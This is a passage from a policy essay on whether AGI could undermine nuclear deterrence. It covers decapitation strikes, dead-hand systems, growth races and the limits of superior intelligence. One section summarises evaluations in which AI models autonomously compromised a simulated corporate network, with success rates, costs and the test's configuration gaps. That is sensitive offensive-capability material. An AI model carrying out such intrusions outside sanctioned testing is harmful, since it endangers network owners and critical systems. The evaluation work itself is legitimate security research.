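An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) argues that an attack destroying most American nuclear forces is extremely difficult to imagine, but notes that there are far fewer command centres to hit. The United States therefore has aircraft from which its leaders can give orders, and procedures that let the president order a launch before enemy warheads arrive. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that killing the leadership would delay retaliation by only minutes or hours. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons in that time.

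AI is improving fastest at cyberattack, which might disable the same systems. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that, unlike earlier test networks, had no deliberate weakness. The models had to take control of the company's research computers without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The institute had spent five months building the network. It had reported only in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its test on a small, weakly defended network.

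The network had automatic protections but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the institute had turned off some Windows protections, and that a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore could not show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage. But the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better set-up or a larger budget might improve them.

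The result suggests that military networks resembling a company's, such as those for supplies and maintenance, are vulnerable. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear command. The models started with a connection to their target, which they would not have with an air-gapped system, one with no link to outside networks. They could also explore for hours without anyone responding. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to disable many unfamiliar systems at once, without rehearsing on the real ones, and a single alarm might trigger the retaliation the attack was meant to prevent.

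Models also do worse on real products than on simulated networks. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Britain's cyber-security agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

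Air gaps can fail. The Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. The damage took months and Iran replaced the machines, so the attack fell far short of disabling an arsenal in minutes. Fearon recommends stricter isolation and printed tables of random codes, both of which are cheap.

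A frightened government could go further and let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically if its leaders die. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet version, and North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an immediate nuclear strike. Such measures make a disarming strike much harder, but they also make an accidental war more likely.

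### Weapons nobody has thought of

Aschenbrenner's last possibility is a weapon based on science that does not yet exist, perhaps one that deactivates nuclear warheads from a distance. No defender can prepare specifically for such a weapon. Fearon objects that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, one can imagine endless threats, and there is no sensible policy for dealing with them. He accepts that some would be unanswerable, and writes that he is not sure what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders.

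The atomic bomb rested on a discovery made less than seven years before Hiroshima, so another surprise is possible. But the attacker would have to trust its new weapon to work against every part of the enemy's arsenal the first time. A varied arsenal is the best protection, since a weapon that finds submarines might be useless against bombs on aircraft or in tunnels.

All four routes are hard to test, because a state can't rehearse destroying another country's entire nuclear force the way an air force can practise bombing. AGI could run better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether their predictions were right. This uncertainty should deter a careful leader, but it might not deter an overconfident one.

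### What intelligence cannot win

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even in conventional war, superior intelligence would bring fewer easy victories than one might expect. Armies avoid being predictable by choosing among several plans partly at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If a general hides a unit in one of ten equally good places, chosen at random, an enemy relying on reasoning alone cannot guess the place more than one time in ten on average. Better sensors might find the unit more often, so the argument limits only AGI's ability to predict where it is.

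Some of the cleverest military victories were risky. The French and British could have cut off the German army that attacked through the Ardennes in 1940 if they had reacted faster. In Weisiger's view, AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

Weisiger also expects the side with AGI to lose many of its machines, because any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. This has happened to drones in Ukraine, where both armies use jamming and nets against them. The side with AGI would need to keep replacing its machines, so its factories' output would limit what it could do. This objection is weaker if AGI also runs the factories. Fearon himself thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's.

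Victory might not bring the political result the winner wanted, either. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to establish the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks people who suspected a conqueror of using AI propaganda might resist even more stubbornly.

Nuclear weapons make conquest much harder still. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

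For this reason Goldstein and Salib think the future of deterrence matters more than who wins the race to AGI. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that if deterrence seems likely to fail, every nuclear power will take dangerous steps to save it, whoever is ahead. The second point is weaker than the first, because if deterrence did fail, one country could dictate terms to all the others, and it would matter a great deal which country that was.

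Even if nuclear deterrence still protects a rival from invasion, that rival could lose a great deal. The United States did not threaten nuclear war to keep Russia out of Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could credibly do so to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with AGI might therefore win a series of regional wars even if it could never invade its main rival.

### Winning by growth

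The leader might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Aschenbrenner thinks robots and AI could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies start out the same size, and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade.

At market exchange rates, the United States already has that kind of lead over Russia, yet it cannot dictate Russian policy. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make the same comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026). Wealth would still let the leader win allies, build larger conventional forces and, eventually, pay for the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. Growth is therefore more dangerous to a nuclear-armed rival when it pays for the other routes than on its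 own.

The leader would also have to keep its rival out of the boom. If the rival started growing at 30 per cent one year later, the leader's economy would end up only about a quarter larger. The leader could refuse to sell its rival advanced chips, or offer a share of its new wealth in return for limits on the rival's AI. If neither worked, it would have to use force against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

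Rivals could also act first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind it. But Pimpale thinks that sabotage would work only before the lead became too large, and that attacks on data centres could start a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike might make a government quick to fire in a crisis.
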